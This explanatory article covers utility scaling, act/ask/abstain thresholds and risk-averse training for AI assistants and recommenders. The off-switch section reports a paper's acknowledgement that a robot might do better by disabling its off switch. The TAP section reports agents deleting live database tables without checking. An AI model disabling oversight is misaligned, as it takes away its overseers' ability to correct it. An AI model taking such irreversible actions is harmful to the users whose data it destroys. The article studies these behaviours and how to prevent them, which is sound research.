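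People don't answer such questions consistently. Hines recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 80% of participants preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.8 × u($4,000) is less than u($3,000). The second implies that 0.2 × u($4,000) is more than 0.25 × u($3,000). Multiplying both sides by 4 shows that 0.8 × u($4,000) is more than u($3,000), which contradicts the first, so no utility function fits both majority choices.

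People seem to have valued certainty for its own sake. The question about the dinners also includes a guaranteed option, so it would probably produce a larger L than a question comparing two gambles. A designer could ask both kinds of question and see whether the recommendation changes. If L is 60 with one and 45 with the other, the inconsistency doesn't matter here, because A is better at both values.

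### Two descriptions of the same person

Averaging over candidate utility functions has a deeper problem, which remains even if people answer every question consistently. Boutilier (2002) warned in a footnote to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that the average makes sense only under certain "calibration assumptions" about the functions. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) is devoted to this problem and starts from the point that decisions based on the average are sensitive to how the designer chooses to represent each utility function.

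The cause is that utility has no fixed scale or zero point. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves every choice between gambles the same, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is warmer. The choice of scale doesn't matter when there is one utility function, but with several, the designer has to decide how large a unit on each scale is compared with a unit on the others.

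Suppose the recommender doesn't know whether a diner likes chilli and thinks the two possibilities equally likely.

| Candidate function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes chilli | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Dislikes chilli | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Average | 70 | 75 | 60 |

B has the highest average. Doubling every number in the second row and then subtracting 70 gives 70 for A, 30 for B and 50 for C. The row still describes the same diner, who ranks A first, then C, then B, and finds C exactly as good as a coin toss between A and B. But the averages are now 70 for A, 65 for B and 55 for C, so A has the highest.

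The multiplication caused this by changing how much B's disadvantage under the second function counts against its advantage under the first. B gains 30 if the diner likes chilli and loses 20 if they don't, so multiplying the second function by more than 1.5 makes the loss larger than the gain. The subtraction had no effect, because subtracting a constant from one candidate function changes every option's average by the same amount. Switching to expected regret doesn't help, since it always picks the option with the highest average.

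A natural remedy is to put every function on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, as Hines and Boutilier both do. If we scale using just these three restaurants, the values of A, B and C are 0.25, 1 and 0 for the diner who likes chilli, and 1, 0 and 0.5 for the diner who dislikes it. A now wins with an average of 0.625, against 0.5 for B. But if C closes and we rescale using only A and B, each is worth 1 to one diner and 0 to the other, so they tie. Closing a restaurant that neither candidate function ranks first has changed how the other two compare.

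### When averaging is sound

Averaging works if one unit of utility represents the same amount of benefit under every candidate function. The ratings alone can't establish this, but some other judgements can.

Boutilier looks for the answer in the axioms of decision theory, which do suggest one. We can treat the diner's unknown taste as another chance event, so that the outcomes become combinations such as "dinner at B for someone who likes chilli" and "dinner at B for someone who doesn't". If someone's preferences between gambles on these combined outcomes satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a single utility function covers them all. Its unit is the same for every taste, and averaging over tastes is ordinary expected utility.

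Sometimes a real person can supply those preferences. A diner who has never eaten chilli doesn't know which row of the table describes them, but can say how likely they would have to be to enjoy it for B to be worth trying. If they say 40%, the original table is right, because 0.4 × 30 equals 0.6 × 20. If they say 57%, the doubled version is right. But if the diner knows they hate chilli and the recommender doesn't, none of the diner's choices will reveal the exchange rate, so the designer has to judge it.

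Shared reference outcomes are the usual way to make that judgement. If every candidate function gives 0 to the same outcome and 100 to the same other outcome, none of the functions can be rescaled or shifted. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) requires utility functions to have the same zero and scale before they are compared, and assumes that those in its database already do. In a typical medical question of the kind that Chajewska and colleagues describe, a pill might cure the patient or cause a painless death. These two outcomes can fix the ends of the scale, but they don't guarantee that its units are equal across patients. A parent of small children and a very old patient may both rank cure above death but differ in how much they have to lose, and a scale from 0 to 1 treats the difference between cure and death as equally large for both.

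Money is another possible reference, and Boutilier suggests it to readers worried by the problem. Suppose the diner would pay £15 extra to eat at B instead of A if they like chilli, and £10 extra to eat at A if they don't. B is then better by £2.50 on average, and would stop being better if the second figure reached £15. Using money seems reasonable when the candidates are two guesses about one person, whose income doesn't depend on a taste for chilli. It works less well when they represent a rich person and a poor one, because a pound means more to the poor one.

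Conventions for fixing the scale of a utility function remain common, and two that look equivalent can lead to different recommendations. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) models utility as a weighted sum of an outcome's features. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no preference, so the paper fixes their size, in some places by making the weights add up to 1 and in others by making their squares add up to 1. It uses both because it combines elicitation algorithms designed for one or the other. Both conventions describe a single person's preferences equally well, but the option with the highest average utility across several candidate sets of weights can depend on which convention is used.

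The way preference weights are scaled can change which option has the higher average score, even when the diner's preferences stay the same. Suppose a diner is equally likely to care only about food or to care equally about food and quiet. If the weights must add up to 1, they are 1 and 0 in the first case and 0.5 and 0.5 in the second. If their squares must add up to 1, the first pair stays the same and the second becomes about 0.71 and 0.71. One restaurant scores 9 for food and 1 for quiet, and another scores 6 and 9. The first restaurant has the higher average score when the weights add up to 1, at 7 to 6.75. The second has the higher average when their squares do, at 8.3 to 8.0.

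If no convention is well justified, a designer can still test whether the choice of scale matters. If one option is best under every candidate function, the choice of scale doesn't change the recommendation. Otherwise, the break-even point gives the designer a specific question to answer. In the chilli example, the question is whether a disappointed diner loses more than 1.5 times as much as the first table implies.

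### Reward scores are log-odds

In a reward model, the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores is the predicted log-odds of choosing one option over the other, so the unit of the scores isn't arbitrary. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% chance of choosing an option into 88%, and both predictions could be checked against the data. But treating each unit of score as the same amount of benefit is a further assumption, which the training data don't test.

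Suppose raters prefer a clear answer to a clumsy one 95% of the time, and prefer an answer with the correct dose of a drug to one with a dangerous dose equally often. The reward gap is about 2.9 in both cases, so the reward model penalizes the two faults equally. If the wrong dose is hard to spot and only 60% of raters choose the correct answer, that gap shrinks to 0.4, and the model penalizes the dangerous dose about a seventh as much as the clumsy prose.

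*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes the ambiguity precisely for a related model of choice, in which a separate number measures how sensitive the chooser is to differences in expected utility. Multiplying all the utilities by 10 and dividing the sensitivity by 10 leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A score gap of 2 could therefore come from a careful rater comparing two answers of nearly equal value, or from a careless one comparing answers of very different value. The paper removes the ambiguity by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, but standard Bradley-Terry training has no such reference outcomes. The penalty that keeps an ensemble's scores centred on zero fixes their zero point and leaves their scale open, and the chilli example shows that the choice of zero point is harmless.

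The ambiguity also affects averages across groups of raters. Suppose one group prefers response a to b with a probability of 88%, a score gap of 2, and an equally large group prefers b to a with a probability of 73%, a gap of 1 the other way. Averaging the gaps favours a by 0.5. But if the second group has just as much at stake and answers half as consistently, the true benefits cancel out. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a single model trained on the pooled comparisons ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count, not by this average.

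When a system knows the scores and only wants the highest one, their scale doesn't matter, because any rescaling that preserves the order picks the same response. The scale does matter when the system averages over uncertain scores. Say response X has a 90% chance of a true score of 3 and a 10% chance of 0, while response Y certainly scores 2. X has the higher average, 2.7 to 2. X is a sensible choice if a score of 0 means a dull answer, but Y is better if it means a dangerous dose, with an extra loss of more than 7 on the same scale. The scores are identical in both cases, so a better estimate of their uncertainty can't distinguish them. The designer needs a separate estimate of harm, such as ratings of how severe a bad response would be, and a judgement about how much quality is worth giving up to avoid it.

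## Confidence thresholds for recommending, asking or staying silent

So far the recommender has always had to pick a restaurant, but often it can also ask first or do nothing. An assistant that finds an email about dinner could book a table, ask whether the person wants one, or leave the email alone. The best choice depends on how likely the person is to want the booking, and on how bad it would be to make an unwanted booking or miss a wanted one.

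### From four outcomes to one threshold

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper from Microsoft Research, reduces the choice between acting and doing nothing to four outcomes. The person either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Each combination has a utility. If p is the probability that the person wants the action, then

EU of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

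EU of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

Let b be the benefit of a wanted action, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted), and let c be the cost of an unwanted one, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves pb − (1 − p)c. Acting is better when this is positive, which means

p > c / (c + b)

With b = 10 and c = 30, the system should act only if p is above 0.75. If the person can cancel the booking with one click, c might be only 2, and the threshold falls to 0.17.

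The threshold also depends on the person's situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is absorbed in another task, which raises c and the threshold. Someone in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, which raises b and lowers the threshold.

For the restaurants, the rule gives the same answer as choosing by the average. Suppose A is the diner's usual place and is worth exactly 70 points, and the assistant could book B instead. B has a 58% chance of being better. When it is better, it is better by 21.9 points on average, and when it is worse, it is worse by 18.2. The threshold is 18.2 / (18.2 + 21.9), or 45%, so the assistant should book B. If a designer required 75% confidence to be safe, the assistant would never book B. That requirement makes sense only if the average loss when B is worse is three times the average gain when B is better.

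People may find it hard to say what b and c are, but their decisions are evidence of the ratio between them. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analysed how many yes-or-no decisions an observer needs to see to infer how someone trades off the two kinds of error. They found that this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain, and possible even if the person doesn't decide optimally. The threshold formula suggests why. Someone who accepts a booking at p = 0.8 and declines one at 0.7 has a cost between 2.3 and 4 times the benefit, whereas accepting at 0.99 and declining at 0.05 would be consistent with almost any ratio.

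### Adding a question

Now suppose the system can ask "Do you want me to book this?" at a cost of d, and the person always answers correctly. The system then acts only when the action is wanted, so asking is worth pb − d compared with doing nothing. It beats doing nothing when p is above d/b. It beats acting at once when the expected cost of an unwanted action, (1 − p)c, is more than d, which means that p is below 1 − d/c. The system should therefore ask when

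d/b < p < 1 − d/c

With b = 10, c = 30 and d = 2, it should ask whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.93.

| Probability that the action is wanted | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −26 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −10 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 7.7 | 8.8 |

Asking is most valuable at the old threshold of 0.75, where acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. It improves the expected result by 7.5 before subtracting the penalty for asking. If that penalty were greater than 7.5, asking would never be worthwhile, and the single threshold would apply again.

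The asking range shrinks if people sometimes give the wrong answer, perhaps because they click without reading. With a 10% error rate, asking is worth 12p − 5 in this example, and the range is 0.42 to 0.89. In Horvitz's version, the penalty for asking can depend on whether the person wants the action. If the penalty is 1 when they do and 4 when they don't, the range is 0.31 to 0.96.

Raising the stakes by multiplying both b and c by 10 leaves the single threshold at 0.75, but if the penalty for asking stays at 2, the asking range grows to between 0.02 and 0.993. This supports the recommendation in *Towards autonomous decision-making* (Peters and Ketter, 2013) that software should make high-value decisions alone only when it is very likely to be right, and otherwise consult the user. Peters and Ketter call it adjustable autonomy when this threshold can change over time.

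Such an arrangement needs informative probabilities from very little data, because an assistant that must first ask hundreds of questions is no help. Peters and Ketter collected ten choices between electricity tariffs from each of 58 people. Their preference model pools data from like-minded people. After about four or five choices per person, its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right than that of one model for everybody or a separate model for each person. With fewer than three choices, the separate models predicted worse than guessing. The experiment tested the certainty estimates, not the decisions an agent would make with them.

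### LookOut and the option of doing less

Horvitz built these rules into LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. Its initial training data were about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut waited, asked the user, or filled in a draft appointment for the user to edit. Users could enter their own utilities for the outcomes, or set the two thresholds directly.

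If LookOut couldn't identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the relevant week or month of the calendar instead of guessing. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, because a partial result still brings the user closer to the goal and leaves less to undo. A restaurant assistant that is confident about the evening but not the restaurant could likewise hold the time in the diary and leave the choice of restaurant open.

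Doing less can also help when the system is unsure whether the person wants help at all. Suppose opening the calendar brings a benefit of 7 if it is wanted and a loss of 1 if it isn't, while the other numbers stay at 10, 30 and 2. The system should then do nothing when p is below 0.125, open the calendar up to 0.5, ask up to 0.93, and make the appointment above that. A partial action that does little harm when unwanted replaces asking at the lower end of the asking range, where most people would answer no.

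Timing also affects how disruptive an offer is. In studies with several users, Horvitz found that people spent longer on longer messages before they wanted help with scheduling, up to a limit. LookOut therefore delayed its offers according to the length of the message. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited before withdrawing, and it waited longer when p was higher.

### Leaving the person a veto

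A system can also ask by proposing an action that the person may veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this case to find out when a robot would have reason to let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. Acting gives the human utility U, which the human knows but the robot doesn't, and switching off gives 0. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

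A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. In every case this is at least as good as U and at least as good as 0. Its average is therefore at least as high as the average from always acting or never acting:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as for the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

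Let U be the gain from eating at B instead of A, with A again worth exactly 70. U has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 25. Booking B at once is worth 5 on average. Proposing B and letting the diner decide is worth about 12.7, because the diner vetoes B in the 42% of cases where it would be worse, avoiding an average loss of 18.2 in those cases. The assistant should therefore wait for an answer unless the interruption would take away more than the 7.7 gained by asking. If the standard deviation were 5, waiting would be worth 5.4, a gain of only 0.4. The standard deviation therefore largely determines whether to consult the diner, although it had no effect on the choice between restaurants.

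These figures assume that the diner knows how the meal at B would turn out. A real diner may know only the menu. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because what the car should do is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. For a human who makes mistakes and a robot whose belief about U is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

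gain from waiting = σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × P(correction)

Sensitivity is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U. A correction occurs when the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of corrections that depend on U. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were random, like a lightning strike that disables the robot.

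Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, derive an exact formula for a human whose judgement contains normal noise. It gives these values for proposing B, compared with 5 for booking it at once:

| Standard deviation of the noise in the diner's judgement | Model's standard deviation for U is 25 | Model's standard deviation for U is 5 |
|---|---|---|
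| 0 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| 25 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

In the second row, with a standard deviation of 25 for U, the first term of the gain is 7.0 and the second is 2.2, so the gain is 4.8. Noise of about 100 points reduces it to zero. In the same row, if the model's standard deviation is 5 when it should be 25, the assistant calculates the value of asking the diner as 3.3 instead of 9.8, and books without asking.

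A model with no uncertainty treats U as known, so it calculates that a veto from someone who makes mistakes can only do harm. If communication takes time or effort, the model has no reason to defer even to a person who never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's utilities from 30 noisy comparisons. A version that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred, as the mathematics predicts. Three versions that approximated the uncertainty in different ways sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions.

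In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, exaggerating a robot's uncertainty about U, the utility of an action to the human, made the robot less useful. The human benefited most when the robot's variance matched the correct one. The loss from exaggeration grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from, since a very uncertain robot is bad at choosing what to propose. Their model assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. They acknowledge that with other sources of information, a robot might do better by disabling its off switch, learning more, and then deciding.

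### What recommenders gain by staying silent

Recommender systems usually fill every slot in a list, however uncertain the last few items are. In *Exploiting recommendation confidence in decision-aware recommender systems*, Mesas and Bellogín (2020) tested the effect of leaving slots empty. On 100,000 MovieLens ratings, they used a form of matrix factorisation that predicts ratings from a few hidden traits of users and films and can also give each prediction a standard deviation. They removed every film whose prediction had a standard deviation above a threshold and recommended up to ten of the rest. They measured precision as the share of the ten slots that contained a film the user had rated in the held-out data, whether or not the user liked it.

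| Uncertainty threshold | Users who received any recommendation | Precision for those users | Precision across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| 0.98 | 100% | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.88 | 95.6% | 0.181 | 0.173 |
| 0.84 | 59.0% | 0.283 | 0.167 |
| 0.82 | 28.2% | 0.326 | 0.092 |

The last column multiplies the two before it, so users who received nothing count as zero. The strictest threshold more than triples precision for users who still receive recommendations, but the total number of hits is about the same as with no threshold. Moderate thresholds nearly double the total, because the filter, besides shortening lists, replaces uncertain films in the top ten with more certain ones.

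The benefit depends on the measure of uncertainty. Mesas and Bellogín also tested a nearest-neighbour recommender, which predicts a user's rating from the ratings of similar users. Requiring at least five of those users to have rated a film raised precision from 0.037 to 0.245, and 99.7% of users still received recommendations. But the share of the catalogue it recommended fell from 62% to 32%, and the recommended films were more popular. Filtering by how much the similar users' ratings varied gave no improvement on any of three datasets, possibly because the first filter detects a lack of data, while the second mostly detects disagreement about films that people do watch.

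A system judged only on precision might score best by making one safe recommendation to one person. Mesas and Bellogín therefore propose a score that gives partial credit for empty slots. In a five-slot list with two hits, the score is 0.40 if the other three slots are misses and 0.64 if they are empty. Each empty slot in this example is worth 0.4 of a hit, and the credit is larger for more accurate lists. The uncertainty threshold that scored best was 0.86, which still served 81% of users. The size of the credit reflects a judgement about how bad a poor recommendation is compared with none, and users may judge this differently.

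### Thresholds inside training rewards

Developers set a similar trade-off when they train language models to answer questions or say "I don't know". *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common reward scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is above zero only when p is above 0.5, so the scheme favours answering over abstaining whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

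This is Horvitz's threshold with b = c = 1. A threshold of 0.75 would require a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, the threshold is also 0, and training encourages the model to guess every time. Pan, Zhao and colleagues describe an alternative by other researchers in which the user states a risk level t and an abstention earns 2t − 1. Answering is then better than abstaining exactly when p is above t, so the user can set different thresholds for a medical question and a pub quiz.

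Pan, Zhao and colleagues' method adjusts the training signal for abstaining according to the difficulty of the question. During training, the model produces eight responses to each question, and p̂ is the share of its attempted answers that are correct. The method adds 1 − 2p̂ to the signal for each abstention, which encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. Because this adjustment is zero when p̂ is 0.5, the break-even point stays at 0.5, the same fixed threshold they criticise in the standard scheme. The adjustment changes how strongly training pushes the model towards abstaining below that point and towards answering above it.

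The improvement was modest. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters and tested them on AbstentionBench, a set of questions, many without a proper answer. In the main comparison of adjustment strengths, the method beat the fixed rewards at abstaining on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost unchanged (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from a single training run.

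### When stated preferences leave the answer open

These thresholds all assume that the system can tell when it doesn't know enough about a person's preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026), using questions that a person's stated preferences either settle or leave open. If a diner prefers A to B and B to C, it follows that they prefer A to C. But the ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have a voucher for A or vouchers for both B and C.

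The four models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight OSS-120B. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The four did much worse on questions that the preferences left open than on matching questions that the preferences settled, and in several settings they almost never recognised that the answer was open. The gap was smallest when an item was missing from a list and largest for comparisons, where nothing is visibly missing and the model has to work out that no answer follows.

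On open questions about bundles like the vouchers, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it had only 1 item and the other had 20. Few responses called this an assumption, and counting those responses as correct hardly changed the results. For an assistant with a threshold of 0.75, a hidden assumption like this is worse than an ordinary error, because the assistant answers confidently and makes a booking when it should have assigned a probability near 0.5 and asked the user.

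Giving the models the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks, but not reliably. When the models had to find out whether a chain of stated comparisons connected two items, the option made Gemini better at recognising open questions, but it also led Claude to choose the option when a chain did exist. Even without the option, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and declared that the items couldn't be compared. Explicitly telling the models not to make assumptions didn't reliably fix the errors.

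Hosseini and colleagues also let the models write and run code. On questions with an answer, this eliminated the errors that came from long lists. On the open bundle and ranking questions, every answer was still wrong, because the models wrote their assumptions into the programs. Standard algorithms can quickly determine whether stated preferences settle any of these questions. A developer can run such a check outside the language model and have the assistant ask the user whenever the preferences don't settle the question.

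## Trading average value against risk

An extra loss for dinners below 50 points made A the better recommendation for some diners. But harm rarely begins at one exact score. More often, each point lost hurts somewhat more than the last, and a recommender can represent that with a curved utility function.

### Concave utility and the risk premium

A utility function is concave if each extra point of satisfaction adds less utility than the one before. The square root is a simple example. Suppose a dinner is equally likely to score 40 or 100, so its average score is 70 points. The square roots are 6.32 and 10, which average 8.16. A dinner certain to give that utility would score 8.16² = 66.6 points. This is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure score that the diner finds as good as the gamble. The remaining 3.4 points are the risk premium, the largest drop in average score the diner would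 accept to avoid the uncertainty.

Exponential utility gives a simpler formula:

u(x) = −exp(−ax)

The number a measures risk aversion. For a normal distribution, the average of exp(−ax) is exp(−a × mean + a² × variance / 2). Setting this equal to exp(−a × certainty equivalent) and solving gives

certainty equivalent = mean − (a/2) × variance

To make *a* easier to judge, the last column of the table shows how many points the person would give up to avoid a coin toss between gaining 20 points and losing 20.

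| Risk aversion a | A | B | C | Price of avoiding the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 69.9 | 71.9 | 60.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/60 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 60.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 69.4 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 58.1 | −222 | 58.1 | 19.3 |

The choice moves from B to A at a = 1/60, which looks like ordinary caution. It moves from A to C only at about a = 0.95. At that value, the person would give up more than 19 of the 20 points at stake to avoid the toss, and hardly anyone is that cautious about dinner.

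B's certainty equivalent is as low as −222 because a normal distribution has no lower limit. If half of B's customers value it at 100 and half at 50, its certainty equivalent can't fall below 50. At a = 0.1 the exact value is then 56.9, while the formula gives 43.8. Averaging exp(−ax) directly is safer for distributions that are far from normal.

Under exponential utility, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which option is chosen. This suits reward models, because their scores have no fixed zero. The scale of the scores does matter, so if they all double, the risk-aversion coefficient a has to halve to keep the choices the same.

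### The same formula from distrust

A designer can reach this formula without assuming that anybody dislikes risk. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who may swap the model's predictive distribution for a worse one. The adversary pays β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Against a normal distribution, the adversary's best move leaves the option worth

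mean − variance / (2β)

This is the exponential formula with a = 1/β. With β = 60, the adversary lowers B's mean from 75 to 64.6 and incurs a penalty of 5.2. Adding the penalty to the lowered mean gives B a value of 69.8, level with A.

The two readings require different evidence. Evidence of a taste for safety has to come from the person's choices, while distrust should depend on how wrong the model has been. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to a number that developers already use in training to limit how far a language model moves from its starting point. They do this for simplicity, to avoid tuning another setting, and say that the two numbers need not be equal.

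They also derive a version with the opposite sign, mean + variance/(2β), from a Bayesian treatment of the same training problem, so that uncertainty raises an option's score. The penalty for uncertainty therefore comes from assuming an adversary, not from the algebra.

A variance penalty has the most effect when options differ in how uncertain they are, because if their variances were equal, the penalty would lower every score by the same amount. In the simulations in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, for example, penalising variance narrowed the range of results much more when the reward variances ran from 3 to 100 than when they ran from 3 to 10. According to the paper, however, the unpenalised policy may achieve a higher reward when the reward estimates are close to the truth.

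### Averaging the worst cases

Variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad side, by averaging the results in the worst given share of cases. For the worst 10% of a normal distribution, it is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations, which makes it a kind of lower confidence bound. The three restaurants score

A: 70 − 1.755 × 5 = 61.2

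B: 75 − 1.755 × 25 = 31.1

C: 60 − 1.755 × 2 = 56.5

Value at risk, an older measure, is only the cutoff for the worst 10% of dinners, which is 43 for B. If the worst 5% of dinners at B became far worse, value at risk would stay at 43, but the CVaR would fall.

A has the best CVaR even though C has the smallest spread, because A's higher mean also raises its values in the bad cases. C would have a better CVaR than A only if CVaR were averaged over roughly the worst 1 in 900 cases.

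### Bayesian robust optimisation

CVaR alone ignores the other 90% of cases. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore proposed maximising a mixture, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

w × average + (1 − w) × CVaR

B is 5 points better than A on average but 30.1 points worse in the bad cases, so B is the better choice only if 5w > 30.1(1 − w), which means the weight w on average value must be above about 0.86. C is worse than A on both measures, so it is never the best choice.

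The method, BROIL for short, is for robots that learn from demonstrations. Many reward functions can fit a few demonstrations, so the robot samples candidates in proportion to how plausible they are. It computes each plan's expected return under every candidate, then takes the average and the CVaR of those returns. This makes the robot cautious when it is unsure what the demonstrator wants.

Brown and colleagues turn the search for the best plan into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. They describe a plan by how often it takes each action in each state. Those frequencies have to balance, so that arrivals in a state match departures, and the return under any candidate is a weighted sum of them. CVaR fits in through one extra variable s:

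CVaR = the maximum over s of s − (average shortfall below s) / (share of cases)

The best s is the point where the bad cases begin. The program handled thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

One experiment used a factory machine that ages through four states. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is cheap on average but carries a growing chance of very expensive damage. The best plan never replaced anything when all the weight was on the average return. When all the weight was on the worst 1% of cases, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Intermediate weights lowered the average return slightly and greatly improved the bad cases.

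In a second experiment, the robot saw one demonstrated route across white squares and had to decide whether to take a shortcut through red ones, whose penalty it didn't know. Here the most cautious plan depended on how Brown and colleagues measured performance. It avoided red squares when they measured performance relative to the demonstrator, but took a shortcut through one when they used the plain return, because white squares might carry a penalty too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them.

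A recommender faces the same choice of baseline. If A is the diner's usual place, we can measure B by its gain or loss relative to A. That difference has a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 25.5 and a CVaR of −39.7. Measured this way, B needs a weight of 0.89 instead of 0.86.

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known rules for moving between them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements by improving the plan in small steps. At each step, the method scores the robot's recent behaviour under every candidate and gives more weight to the candidates under which that behaviour scores badly. With w = 0.5 and a focus on the worst 10%, a candidate in that 10% counts eleven times as much as an equally probable candidate outside it.

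In one test, a simulated robot had to learn how to collect rubbish using only three comparisons between demonstrations. With the cautious method, it picked up 8.4 pieces per run, compared with 1.6 for a method that maximised the average inferred reward and 3.4 for the best of the other methods. The average reward function gave about as much credit for staying in the safe area as for collecting rubbish, so a robot maximising it had little reason to collect any. The cautious method also required the robot to do well under candidate reward functions that gave no credit for staying in the safe area. In a boxing video game, the cautious method scored 23.9 and the best alternative scored 1.7.

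These are large gains, but for both tasks Javed and colleagues reported the weight that worked best, which was 0.8 for rubbish and 0.3 for boxing. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell which weight works best. Training also became unstable at weights near zero. In a navigation task, a weight of 0 gave a worse average and a worse CVaR than a weight of 0.2.

### Tail-Aware Post-training

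An agent can know exactly what the user wants and still face risk, because it doesn't know the state of the world. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) study this case for language model agents in *TAP* (Tail-Aware Post-training). In one of their tasks, a user asks the agent to delete three database tables that a company has replaced. In 10% of runs, a nightly job still uses the tables, and they hold 1,126 prices stored nowhere else. The agent can check first, which takes a little extra work, or delete the tables at once.

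Their worked example has the same structure. Acting at once loses 1.5 with a probability of 10%, for an average loss of 0.15, and checking always costs 0.3, so the average favours acting at once. With exponential utility and a = 2, acting at once is as bad as a sure loss of

½ × ln(0.9 + 0.1 × e³) = 0.534

Checking is now better by 0.234.

The usual training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average. Suppose that eight of ten attempts act without checking and earn 1, one checks first and earns 0.7, and one acts without checking, hits a hazard and earns −0.5. Checking earns less than the average of 0.82, so GRPO discourages it. GRPO discourages the harmful attempt more strongly, but the eight successes outweigh that, and the agent learns to act without checking. TAP gives attempts exponentially more weight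 the worse they go. The harmful attempt gets about 98.5% of the weight, so the training signal becomes positive for checking and negative overall for acting without checking.

Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a benchmark of 1,295 tasks, and trained three small open models. The table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, penalties × 8 | TAP |
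|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 56.9% |

When no hazard was present, TAP completed 94% to 99% of the tasks, within five points of GRPO. On a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, harm was between 0% and 28% with TAP and between 86% and 99% with GRPO. On retail tasks where the customer might change their mind, TAP cut Qwen's harm from 51% to 3%.

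Multiplying the penalties by 8 did little because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to a standard spread. In the group of ten, the harmful attempt's rescaled score is −2.94. The larger penalty moves it only to −2.99, and no penalty can push it below −3. Groups without a harmful attempt don't change, so training on them still discourages checking. This is a fault of the training method, because a larger penalty would work with unscaled rewards. In the worked example, checking is better even on average once the possible loss exceeds 3.

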